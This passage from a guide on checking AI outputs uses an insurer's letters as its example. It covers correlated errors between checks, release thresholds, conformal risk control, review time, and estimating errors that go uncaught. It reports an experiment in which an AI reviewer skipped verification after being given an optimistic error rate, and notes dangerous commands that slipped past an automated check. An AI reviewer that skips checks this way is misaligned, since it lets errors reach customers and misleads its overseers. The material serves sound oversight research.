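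If checks with different methods specialise in different kinds of error, together they can miss even fewer errors than independent checks would. Suppose half of the wrong letters contain a false statement and the other half leave something out. One check catches every false statement and no omissions, and another does the reverse. Each misses 50% of the errors, so if their misses were independent, 50 letters would get past both, but here none does. Real checks never divide errors this cleanly, but the fact-listing pipeline that Fox and colleagues tested was better at finding omissions than false statements, so it makes sense to pair it with an ordinary judge.

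A check that uses a different type of software may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares LLM judges with decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Both kinds graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against the same criteria. On the most confident errors of Jev, one of the decision models, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM judge raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some of the shared errors may reflect unwritten conventions among the human graders that no model could have accounted for. But all the judges were using the same text to answer the same question, so it isn't surprising that the same cases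 were hard for all of them.

Using different models makes programs somewhat less likely to fail together, but using different prompts makes hardly any difference. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and simulated votes among groups of five programs. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Mixing prompts raised the figure only from 42% to 44%. The programs also failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted value, where a backup would be most useful.

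The single-model groups still solved more problems overall (94% versus 91%), probably because more of those groups came from stronger models. As in the study by Gorbett and colleagues, accuracy mattered at least as much as diversity.

People probably share fewer errors with models than models share with one another. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison favors people, since their own majority defined the right answers. It also measures how independent people are of each other, but the insurer needs to know how independent its handlers are of its automated checks.

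Adding a different kind of reviewer helps little unless that reviewer is also good at finding errors. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the human testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that got past the automated check. Even if their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped only about 16. Handlers who see an automated verdict before they read a letter may also become less independent of the check, because automation bias would lead them to accept the errors it missed.

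The insurer can measure the overlap directly by running two checks on letters with known errors and counting how many of the first check's misses the second catches. This takes many examples because only the first check's misses count. If the first check misses 20% of 200 known errors, the comparison depends on only 40 errors. If the second check catches 56% of those, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

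## Deciding how much to check and what to do with a flagged output

An organisation can catch more errors by checking more outputs or setting a lower threshold for flagging them, but somebody has to deal with every flag. Whether that is worth the time depends mainly on how common errors are and how much harm each one does if it is missed.

### The load of false alarms

Suppose the insurer replaces its automated check with one that examines every letter, detects 80% of the wrong ones and flags 5% of the correct ones. It flags 160 of the day's 200 wrong letters, along with 490 of the 9,800 correct ones. Handlers therefore get 650 flags a day, about 25% of which are on wrong letters.

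If the insurer then switches to a model that makes a tenth as many errors, only 20 letters a day are wrong. The check flags 16 of those and 499 correct ones. The number of flags falls only to 515, and about 3% of them are real. With p as the model's error rate, d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

share of flags that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With the better model, the insurer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.5% for a quarter of the flagged letters to still be wrong. Otherwise, at five minutes per flag, handlers would spend about 160 minutes reviewing flags for each wrong letter flagged, up from 20.

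A new check may have a false-alarm rate higher than 5%. *VerifierBench* (2026) had language models write programs that check the work of AI agents, then ran the programs on 4,993 test cases, of which 1,566 were correct. The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote wrongly failed 545 of the correct cases (35%). Claude Opus 4.8's failed 480 (31%). Kimi K3's failed 354 (23%), but gave no usable verdict on another 143. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, the insurer's handlers would receive about 3,400 correct letters a day. Before handlers have to rely on a new check, the insurer can easily detect a high false-alarm rate by running the check on old letters that it knows are correct.

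### Release thresholds

Many checks return a score instead of a yes or no, so the organisation has to choose thresholds. The insurer might release letters with a suspicion score below 0.3, send those between 0.3 and 0.9 to a handler, and withhold the rest until someone writes a new draft. Raising the release threshold increases the yield, because more letters go out automatically, but it also increases the escape rate.

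In *DAY24替 Reliability Gate 加上 Answer Contract*, a developer writing as F24131128 (2026) describes a small test of this trade-off. The developer sampled a model's answer to each of 48 questions seven times and released an answer only if enough of the samples agreed. This held back 15 of the 17 wrong answers but released only 30 of the 48 answers, a yield of 62.5%. The target, set beforehand, was to catch at least 80% of the errors with a yield of at least 80%, so the developer recorded the result as a failure.

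No gate could have met that target. Only 31 of the 48 answers were right, and a gate that catches 80% of the errors can release at most three of the 17 wrong answers. It could therefore have released at most 34 answers, or 71%.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a general version of this limit. If a model's error rate is μ and the organisation wants an error rate of at most α among the answers it releases, it must withhold at least this share of all answers:

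(μ − α) / (1 − α)

The minimum assumes that the check withholds only wrong answers. An insurer that wanted to cut its error rate from 2% to 0.5% would have to withhold at least 1.5% of its letters, or 151 a day. Cutting a model's error rate from 42% to 10% would require withholding at least 35.6% of its answers.

Real checks also withhold some right answers, so they need to withhold more than the minimum. Kotte tried to find thresholds that reliably met strict targets for six openly available models on eight sets of tasks. The best of three statistical methods succeeded for only 80 of 716 combinations of model, task, score and target. In many of the other cases, the model's error rate was too far above the target. An organisation can calculate the minimum in a minute, and doing so can help it avoid tuning a check that cannot work.

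### Conformal risk control

If a target is feasible, conformal risk control, a statistical method introduced in 2022, can be used to set the threshold. Suppose 6% of the insurer's refusal letters are wrong, and it wants at most 2% of all refusal letters to be both wrong and released. It picks 499 past refusal letters at random, has experts label each right or wrong, and runs the check on all of them.

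For any threshold λ, let R(λ) be the share of the n labelled letters that are wrong and would be released. The insurer chooses the loosest threshold that satisfies:

(n × R(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 499 letters and a target of 2%, the left side is the number of wrong letters released, plus one, divided by 500. It stays within 2% if the threshold releases at most 9 wrong letters. If 30 of the 499 are wrong, the threshold has to hold back at least 21 of them.

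The extra one in the formula stands for the next letter, which the insurer can't see yet. Suppose the insurer could see it, making 500 letters, and chose the loosest threshold that releases at most 10 wrong ones. If the next letter is equally likely to be any of the 500, the chance that it is wrong and released is at most 10 in 500, or 2%. Without seeing that letter, the insurer counts it as one of the 10 and allows only 9 among the other 499. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the one chosen with all 500 letters visible, so the 2% limit still holds.

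This reasoning works for any model and any score, though a poor score forces the insurer to withhold more letters. But as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the guarantee is an average over the next letter and the choice of labelled letters, so a particular labelled sample can lead to an escape rate above the target. In this example, the true escape rate would fall between about 1% and 3.4% for 95% of samples. An insurer that needs more certainty can label more letters or use a method, like those Kotte tested, that limits the chance of exceeding the target.

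The escape rate is also a share of all letters, not of those released. If the insurer releases 400 of the 499 letters, including 9 wrong ones, the escape rate is 1.8% but the error rate among released letters is 2.25%. This error rate can rise when the insurer tightens the threshold, because most of the extra letters withheld may be correct. Ordinary conformal risk control doesn't work for quantities that behave this way. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes methods that control the error rate among released answers, including COIN and LEC.

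#### When future cases differ from past ones

The guarantee holds only if the labelled and future letters are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states the other conditions: the model must stay fixed, and a stricter threshold must never increase the loss. An insurer that updates its model or labels only the letters customers complained about can still do the calculation, but it loses the guarantee.

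Drift also breaks the guarantee. In the earlier storm example, a rise in complex claims increased the model's error rate from 2% to 3.5%. If the error rate in refusal letters rose by the same proportion, and the check still missed the same share of errors, an escape rate of 2% would also become 3.5%. The threshold would not have changed, so the insurer would have no sign of the problem unless it was tracking its inputs or auditing its letters.

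Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. The changes between datasets were abrupt, and the models' error rates on the new data were above the target to begin with.

Kotte also tried adjusting the threshold after each answer, depending on whether the answer was right. This failed on the same share of transfers, but reduced violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually over time. Those results are hard to interpret, because the rule as printed makes release easier after an error, when it should make it harder. The method also requires finding out quickly which released answers were wrong, and an insurer may not know that for months.

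*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that drift. The insurer would still need recent labelled letters, since nobody can calculate from last year's claims how often the model misreads this month's. The simplest precaution is to label a new sample and recalculate the threshold whenever the model, the documents or the mix of claims changes.

### How long to spend checking

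A threshold determines which letters a handler reads but not how long the handler should spend on each. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, approaches this with search theory, which grew out of US naval research in the 1940s. The reviewer is searching for an error that may or may not be there. If there is one, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time the reviewer takes to find an error. If κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. In Lijo's example, an error takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and leads to 600 minutes of lost time if the reviewer misses it.

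Finding an error therefore saves 590 minutes. In the first minute, the reviewer has about a one in five chance of finding an error if there is one, so if a share q of drafts are wrong, that minute saves about q × 590/5 minutes on average. Checking saves more time than it takes only if q is above 5/590, or 0.85%.

Above it, each further minute of checking is worth a little less, because the reviewer has probably already found any error. The reviewer should stop when the chance that the draft contains an undetected error falls to 0.85%. The best checking time is therefore κ × ln(q/0.85%), and the escape rate is 0.85% however good the model is.

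| Model's error rate | Best checking time per draft | Escape rate | Average cost per draft without checking | Average cost per draft with best checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% | 12 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 60 minutes | 18.3 minutes |
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% | 120 minutes | 22.8 minutes |

In this model, an organisation that switches from an AI system with a 10% error rate to one with a 2% error rate saves eight minutes of checking per draft but lets just as many errors through. Fewer errors escape only once the system's error rate falls below 0.85%. Making errors easier to find also reduces escapes. If the insurer halved the time it takes to find an error, for example by showing each policy clause beside the sentence that relies on it, the escape rate would fall to 0.42%.

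The same calculation shows how much time an automated check can save. With the 650 flags from the start of this section, the 9,350 letters without a flag contain 40 errors, or 0.43%, which is too few to justify reading them. About 25% of the flagged letters are wrong, which justifies 17 minutes on each. Reading, repairs and escaped errors then total about 660 hours a day. Without an automated check, if handlers read every letter for 4.3 minutes, the total would be about 1,580 hours. This assumes that handlers find the flagged errors as easily as any others.

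With the better model, only 3% of flags are real, but that is still above the 0.85% threshold, so each flagged letter is worth six and a half minutes of a handler's time. A low share of real flags alone is not a reason to switch off a check. The practical difficulty is getting people to read carefully when they expect to find nothing.

#### The cost of too much trust

A reviewer who overestimates the model will appear more productive. Suppose a model gets 10% of drafts wrong but the reviewer believes the figure is 1%. The reviewer spends less than a minute on each draft instead of 12.3, and the escape rate rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. For a reviewer who believes the error rate is m times lower than it is, and who still checks a little, the net loss per draft is:

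κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

For m = 10, this is 5 × (10 − 1 − 2.3), or 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who instead overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes per draft, so it is safer to assume a high rate when the true one is uncertain.

#### How far the model holds

The exact formulas depend on the assumed search curve. When Lijo tried curves in which detection slows down or speeds up with time, the escape rate was no longer constant. Too much trust still never improved the outcome, and in 11 of 12 comparisons it made the work both faster and worse. Lijo also considered a reviewer who stops at the first error found. The escape rate was 0.84% for a model with a 2% error rate and 0.60% for one with a 30% error rate, so slightly more errors escaped with the better model.

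The assumption that a reviewer with enough time will find any error is more doubtful. The physicians and programmers in the experiments on human review missed many errors that they had every opportunity to notice. If 20% of errors are impossible for a reviewer to find, however long the search, those errors escape in addition to the 0.85%. The escape rate is then 2.85% for a model with a 10% error rate and 1.25% for one with a 2% error rate. A better model does reduce escapes in that case, and probably in most real ones.

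The model also assumes that the reviewer takes into account all 600 minutes lost when a letter is wrong, but the customer or another department may lose most of that time. A handler who would lose only 60 of those minutes has no reason to check until the error rate reaches 5/50, or 10%. Paying handlers by the letter would have a similar effect.

Finally, the model assumes at most one error per draft and no false alarms. In practice, a reviewer who wrongly "corrects" a letter loses time and may spoil it. The model's precise numbers are best treated as an illustration. The more reliable lesson is that checking time should depend on the error rate of the drafts being reviewed and the harm an error would do.

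#### The experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on a language model. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short financial briefs, each giving nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the drafts. It could look up one line of a report at a time, and Lijo instructed it to count 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each error that got through. On those numbers, looking up all nine figures saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

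The reviewer checked more when Lijo told it that errors were more common, but in 96% of 120 reviews it looked up either all nine figures or none. At a stated error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three in four reviews, and at 10% or above it checked everything in every review. The theory predicts a gradual increase in checking instead. Partial checking was of some use, since a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three caught 48%.

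Lijo then used 40 drafts from a set in which 30% were wrong and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Based on the time values in the instructions, the false error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes in escaped errors.

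Warning the reviewer to treat the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the harm came entirely from not looking.

This is good evidence that an organisation should not put an optimistic error rate in an AI reviewer's instructions, but weaker evidence for the theory. At a stated rate of 3%, the instructions implied that a full check would cost more than it saved, so the reviewer was mostly following the arithmetic in its instructions. The experiment used one reviewing model and no people. It also couldn't test whether a better drafter leaves the escape rate unchanged, because nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error.

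The drafts turned out to need no review. Claude Haiku 5.5 made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison of 20 briefs, the reviewer checked every figure and found nothing to correct. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having Claude Sonnet 5.5 write the brief alone and took 3.2 times as long. An organisation can know that its drafts need no review only if it has audited enough of them.

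### What to do with a flagged output

The insurer can block a flagged letter, have the model write a new one, have a model or a program repair it, or send it to a handler. If the insurer discovers an error after sending a letter, it can try to undo the error. The table shows what would happen to the 650 flagged letters under various assumptions. The 40 wrong letters that the check missed go out in every case.

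| Response | Letters sent | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flags | 10,000 | 200 |
| Block every flagged letter | 9,350 | 40 |
| Regenerate until the check passes, if 2% of new drafts are wrong | 10,000 | 43 |
| Regenerate until the check passes, if the model repeats each flagged error in nine drafts out of ten | 10,000 | 145 |
| Have a model revise them, if it fixes half of the errors and spoils 10% of the correct letters | 10,000 | 169 |
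| Escalate to a handler who corrects 90% of the errors | 10,000 | 56 |
| Escalate to a handler who corrects a third of the errors | 10,000 | 147 |

Blocking lets through the fewest errors, but 650 customers don't get a letter, and 490 of their letters were fine. That may be acceptable for an optional message, but not for a letter that starts an appeal period. Blocking also makes a system look more accurate than it is. In F24131128's test, the share of correct answers rose from 65% before the gate to 93% of the answers released, but the number of correct answers available to users fell from 31 to 28.

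InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a larger comparison with similar results, a 2026 benchmark of six layers that engineers put around a model to make its output more reliable. Voting among several answers and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not correct wrong ones. Ordinary code that looked up the answer did better than paid models, and the quality of the initial extraction limited how many good records the system could deliver. The article therefore recommends tracking yield and fixing the extraction before adding more checks.

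The self-checks that Kalai and colleagues tested had the same effect. Withholding doubtful records is still useful when a wrong record does more harm than a missing one. But an organisation that pays for five layers of voting and review may only end up discarding more of its output.

#### Regenerating

Writing a new draft can recover an output that blocking would lose. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026), a trained checker decided when a model should redo its work on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model solved 78.8% of the problems with the checker and 68.7% without it. It solved about 77.5% when the experiment was repeated with different random settings, so the gain was not limited to one run.

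Regeneration has limits, however. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) notes that choosing among several attempts can succeed only if at least one is right and the check picks it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that LLM judges and software tests let some wrong answers pass, so an application that keeps trying may stop at a wrong answer that its check misses.

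Suppose the model misapplies clause 6.3 in nine out of ten drafts of the storm letter, and the check misses 20% of wrong drafts and rejects 5% of correct ones. Each attempt then has an 18% chance of passing a wrong draft and a 9.5% chance of passing a correct one, so the first draft to pass will be wrong about 65% of the time. Regeneration works well for random slips but badly for errors the model tends to repeat, so an insurer should limit the number of attempts and send the letter to a handler if no draft passes.

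False alarms can do harm here too, because needless regeneration may give a model more chances to make mistakes. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) offers this only as a conjecture to explain why better checkers did not help much in its programming experiments.

#### Repairing

A repair changes only the faulty part of an output. Code can do this safely when the right value is known. Two of the wrong answers in F24131128's test were "456 seconds" and "441 seconds", where the expected answers were just the numbers. All seven samples agreed in both cases, so the gate released the answers. A format rule would have caught both, and a line of code could have removed "seconds".

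Having a model make the repair is riskier because a false alarm can lead it to spoil correct work, as happened in Theron's experiments. Repairs also add costs that may not show up in a system's failure rate. Fronset's *A Near-Zero LLM Failure Rate Can Still Hide a Heavy Repair Load* reports that only 0.4% of MiniMax M2.5's outputs failed outright, but another 34.3% needed repair before they were usable. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, 98.1% were usable as returned. The figures come from a company's own benchmark of models for paying customers, and the mix of tasks may differ between models, but price comparisons should still separate outputs that are usable as returned from those that need repair.

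The most dependable repair is to have code supply the value instead of the model. Microsoft (2026) describes a system that turns log entries into a document. Code builds each record from the original entry, and the model only decides which section the record belongs in and fills in the few fields that need judgement. A final program adds those answers to the record, and the model can't rewrite anything else. The insurer could likewise use code to insert the amount and the appeal period, and leave the model to explain the decision. The flood letter would then have said 30 days, provided the code read the current policy.

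#### Escalating and undoing

Escalation makes sense when a decision needs judgement or information that the system lacks. Its benefit depends on the size of the queue and on how many flagged errors the handler corrects, which varied widely in the experiments on human review. If the insurer's handlers have time for 300 careful reviews a day and the check sends them 650, they will either fall behind or rush. The insurer would do better to rank the flags by likely harm, give handlers the 300 most serious, and block or regenerate the rest.

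Releasing an output and correcting it later is reasonable if errors are easy to reverse. Lijo calculates a break-even correction time from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks, so the AI was worth using only if someone could find and undo an error in less than 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes. For a group with GPT-4 but no training, the figure was 49 minutes.

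An insurer can make the same calculation for each kind of letter. Correcting a misspelt street name takes a minute, so it is hardly worth delaying a letter to look for one. But by the time anyone notices a wrong refusal, the customer may already have paid for repairs, missed the deadline or given up, so the insurer has to catch that error before sending the letter.

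## Measuring how many errors go uncaught

To decide what to check and what to release, the insurer needs to estimate how many errors remain, and it can't do that from its log of caught errors. In the original example, a day's log contains 276 flags, and the handler confirmed and corrected 72 of them. That count leaves out the other 128 wrong letters, including 8 that the handler approved and the log records as false alarms. If 1,000 letters had been wrong instead of 200, and the check had still flagged 80 of them, the log would look the same, but coverage would be 8% instead of 40%.

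The insurer can estimate how many errors go uncaught by auditing random letters, planting errors, comparing what two reviewers find, or tracking the errors that surface later.

### Random audits

In an audit, an expert compares randomly chosen letters with the policy and the claim file, without knowing whether any check flagged them. Lijo likewise recommends a blind audit after the work is finished. The method relies on the sample being random and the expert finding every error in it.

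Suppose the audit finds nothing wrong. If a share q of all letters is wrong, the chance that k random letters are all correct is (1 − q)^k. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For 300 clean audits, the limit is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of audits gives a good approximation. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.85%, the point at which checking is no longer worthwhile in Lijo's example, the insurer needs 352 clean audits, which take 88 hours at 15 minutes per letter. If one of the letters is wrong, it needs about 560 audits.

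The insurer must fix the number of audits in advance. If it kept auditing until it found 300 clean letters in a row, it would eventually find them with almost any model. The result also applies only to letters of the kind it audited, produced by the same version of the system.

With an escape rate of 1.28%, the insurer has only about a 2% chance of finding no errors in 300 audits. It will usually find a few, which it can use to estimate coverage. It first has a second expert recheck the 204 flagged letters that the handler approved. This reveals the 8 errors the handler missed and brings the number of flagged errors to 80. The insurer then audits a sample of the 9,724 unflagged letters. The table shows typical results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

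| Audit of unflagged letters | Errors found | Estimated unflagged errors per day | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 4 | 130 (35–329) | 38% (20–69%) |
| 3,000 at random | 37 | 120 (85–165) | 40% (33–49%) |
| 3,000, with more from the high-risk group | 97 | 121 (92–149) | 40% (35–47%) |

An audit of 300 letters is enough to show that the error rate is low, but it gives little information about coverage. The larger audits could run over ten days, at 300 letters a day.

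The last row shows the benefit of sampling more heavily where errors are common. Suppose 1,000 of each day's unflagged letters refuse part of a claim, and 90 of those are wrong, compared with 30 of the other 8,724. Over the ten days, the insurer audits 1,000 refusals and 2,000 other letters, and finds 90 errors in the first group and 7 in the second. Dividing 97 by 3,000 would give an error rate of 3.2%, far above the true 1.2%, because refusals make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the letters. The insurer therefore has to weight each audited letter by the number of letters it represents in an average day, which is 1 for a refusal and 8,724/2,000, or 4.36, for any other letter. The estimate is then 90 × 1 + 7 × 4.36, or about 121 errors a day. A plain random sample would need about 5,400 letters to be as precise.

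The insurer can't leave the low-risk group out altogether, since it would then have no evidence that the group is low-risk.

Auditors also make mistakes. In *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift*, people audited a random sample of X-ray reports written by models. Before resolving their differences, they agreed on only 78.1% of judgements about whether a report omitted something and 80.7% of judgements about unsupported findings. If the insurer's auditor misses a third of errors, 300 audits that find no errors support an upper limit on the error rate of about 1.5%, not 1%.

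### Planted errors

Random audits are inefficient when errors are rare. An auditor would have to read about 5,000 of the insurer's drafts to find 100 wrong letters. The insurer could instead plant 100 wrong letters and count how many the check flags. If it flags 40, the estimated coverage is 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Since the check flags 80 real errors each day, the estimated daily total is 80/0.40, or 200.

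The insurer must add the planted letters before the system selects which letters to check. If the insurer plants them only among letters already selected, it measures the detection rate but not reach.

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. They are often easier to find, because whoever plants them changes one detail and leaves the rest of the text intact. Alharbi, for instance, changed a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in one part of a paper while the results still gave the original figure. By contrast, when a model mistakes rain for groundwater, the letter it writes is wrong throughout but doesn't contradict itself.

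A check's overall detection rate can also depend mostly on which kinds of errors researchers plant to test it. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted from ten documents. The model checking the data caught one of the ten wrong publication dates and one of four random passages of text. It missed all 40 cells changed by swapping rows or columns, and cited page numbers to support the wrong entries.

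Putting many errors in one document can make a check look worse than it is. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested whether models could find security flaws in code. Qwen2.5-32B found 70% of the flaws in C files that contained one flaw but 15% in files with nine, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 94% to 46%. If the insurer's wrong letters usually contain one error, the letters planted to test the check should too.

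The best errors to plant are probably real ones from the past. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used NASA specifications into which researchers had put back defects that engineers had found later in development. The insurer could do the same with errors from its audits and complaints, though these would still leave out errors that nobody has ever found.

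### Overlap between two reviewers

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch are marked. The same method, known as capture-recapture, works for errors. Suppose two reviewers read the same letters separately. The first finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found 40 of the first reviewer's 60, or two-thirds. If that reviewer finds two-thirds of all errors, the 50 must be two-thirds of the total:

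estimated total = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The reviewers together found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different errors, so an estimated 5 remain unseen. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) estimate the unseen errors directly by multiplying the numbers that only one reviewer found and dividing by the number that both found, which here gives 20 × 10 / 40 = 5.

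The formula tends to overestimate when the counts are small, so statisticians often use Chapman's version, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. This hardly changes the estimate in our example (74.9). But if the reviewers had found 6 and 5 errors with one in common, Chapman's version would give 20 instead of 30. The 95% interval for our original example runs from the 70 errors already found to about 81.

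#### Shared blind spots

The method assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than any other for the second reviewer to find. Suppose the letters also contain 25 errors that neither reviewer could recognise. The counts of 60, 50 and 40 and the estimate of 75 would not change, but the true total would be 100.

The formula also gives far too low an estimate when two checks tend to miss some of the same errors. The two automated checks each miss 20% of the insurer's 200 wrong letters, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses. Each finds 160 errors, and they have 138 in common. The formula gives 22 × 22 / 138, or between three and four unseen errors, when the true number is 18.

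Two LLM judges could do worse still, since the ones that Rao and Callison-Burch tested usually repeated another model's confident errors.

Briand and colleagues tested the method with professional reviewers at NASA. Six to eight people read each of eight versions of software requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers then applied several estimation formulas to groups of different sizes. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four reviewers no formula was accurate enough to satisfy the researchers. Even the formula they preferred for three reviewers typically gave estimates that were 27% too low.

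El-Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about using just two inspectors. In their simulations, Chapman's formula led to better decisions about whether to reinspect a document than the usual practice of never reinspecting. The findings are compatible, because an estimate can be too low and still be high enough to justify another inspection. An insurer should act on a high estimate, but a low one is only weak evidence that few errors remain. The minimum that Gorbett and colleagues derive from contradictory verdicts has the same limitation.

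A recent test shows how much these estimates depend on using different kinds of sources. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions on a system whose logging components failed and restarted, then estimated how many actions were missing from every log. The sources were two logs of the agent's actions and a record of the changes those actions left behind. With all three, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs that failed integrity checks; counting them as failures would lower the figure to 90%.) With only the two logs, which lost records during the same outages, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

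In simulations, Theodoro also made the logs lose slightly more of the actions that left no visible change. When those actions were a fifth more likely to be lost than other actions, the share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%. The intervals were hardly any wider, so a user could not have detected the problem from the output. An insurer therefore has to judge from the design of its checks whether they are likely to miss the same errors.

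#### Why the estimate can also be too high

False flags raise the estimate because they lengthen one reviewer's list without adding to the overlap. If the second reviewer flags 12 correct statements as well as 50 errors, the formula gives 60 × 62 / 40 = 93. When only one list contains false flags, they multiply the estimate by one divided by that list's precision, the share of its flags that are real. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where a genotyping error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody can recapture. The insurer can avoid this inflation by confirming each flag before counting it and by counting two descriptions of the same error as one.

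The estimated total will also be too large if reviewers specialise in different errors, because their overlap will be small even if every flag is right. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers of the same papers mostly flagged different paragraphs. A handler and an LLM judge could divide errors in the same way.

### Errors that surface later

Some escaped errors eventually lead to a complaint, a successful appeal or a correction. To estimate the total from these, the insurer needs to know what share of escaped errors surface and how long they take to do so. It also has to assume that neither changes.

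Suppose an audit estimates that 2,560 wrong letters escaped in a month, and 128 of them, or one in 20, are eventually discovered, half of those within 60 days. If 80 errors from a later month are discovered within 60 days, the insurer can expect to discover 160 in the end, which implies 160 × 20, or 3,200, escaped errors.

The insurer gets that estimate two months late, and it can be wrong even if everything is counted correctly. A news story about wrongly refused claims could double the number of complaints even if the letters hadn't changed. Successful appeals come only from customers who knew they could appeal and had time to. If a letter leaves out the right to appeal, the customer is less likely to appeal, so the insurer is less likely to discover the omission.

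Later outcomes are therefore a poor substitute for an audit, but they are worth tracking alongside one because they can reveal kinds of error that the auditors didn't know to look for, and the harm those errors did.

### When the answer key is wrong

Each of these methods requires someone to decide which outputs are wrong. When errors are rare, even a careful auditor can distort the result. If 1.28% of released letters are wrong and the auditor finds all of them but also wrongly faults 1% of the correct ones, the measured error rate is 2.27%. A second expert should therefore check every error the auditor reports, which takes little time because few are reported.

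In *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures*, which Poursoltan and colleagues cite, Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2024) tested a system built on a small open model at two San Diego hospitals. The system read patients' records and followed a 63-step procedure to decide whether their treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, met a federal standard. Its results matched those the hospitals had already reported in 90 of 100 cases.

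A physician then reviewed the other 10 and found that the humans had been wrong in four. In one, they had overlooked a blood test that indicated organ failure. The model also made mistakes, such as treating palliative radiotherapy as a decision to give comfort care only. The system scores 90% against the original human answers and 94% after the four are corrected.

Even the 94% figure depends on the model and the humans both being right whenever they agreed. The physician rechecked nine of the 90 agreed cases, chosen at random, and confirmed them all, but by the clean-audit formula, the error rate among agreed cases could still be as high as 28%. Reviewing only disagreements cannot reveal errors that the model and the humans share. It also tends to raise the model's score, because every correction to the human answers counts in the model's favour. The finding that the humans were wrong in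 four of the 10 disagreements also comes from a small sample, and the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

Larger studies of older software also found that the human answers were often wrong:

| Study | Disagreements reviewed | Software right | Humans right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automating Electronic Clinical Data Capture for Quality Improvement and Research* | 2,056 | 38% | 58% | 5% |
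| *Extracting Clinical Features From Dictated Ambulatory Consult Notes* | 138 | 51.4% | 45.6% | 2.8% |

Newer reference data also contain errors. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine hospital data used to test a model were wrong.

An answer key that comes from one of the systems under test is worse, because that system can't fail. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk compared language models with its own code scanner, using the scanner's findings as the reference. The scanner therefore scored 100% for every type of flaw. The models' scores measure how often they agreed with the scanner, not what share of the real flaws they found. An insurer would make the same mistake if it measured a new check against what its old check flagged.

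### Very rare failures

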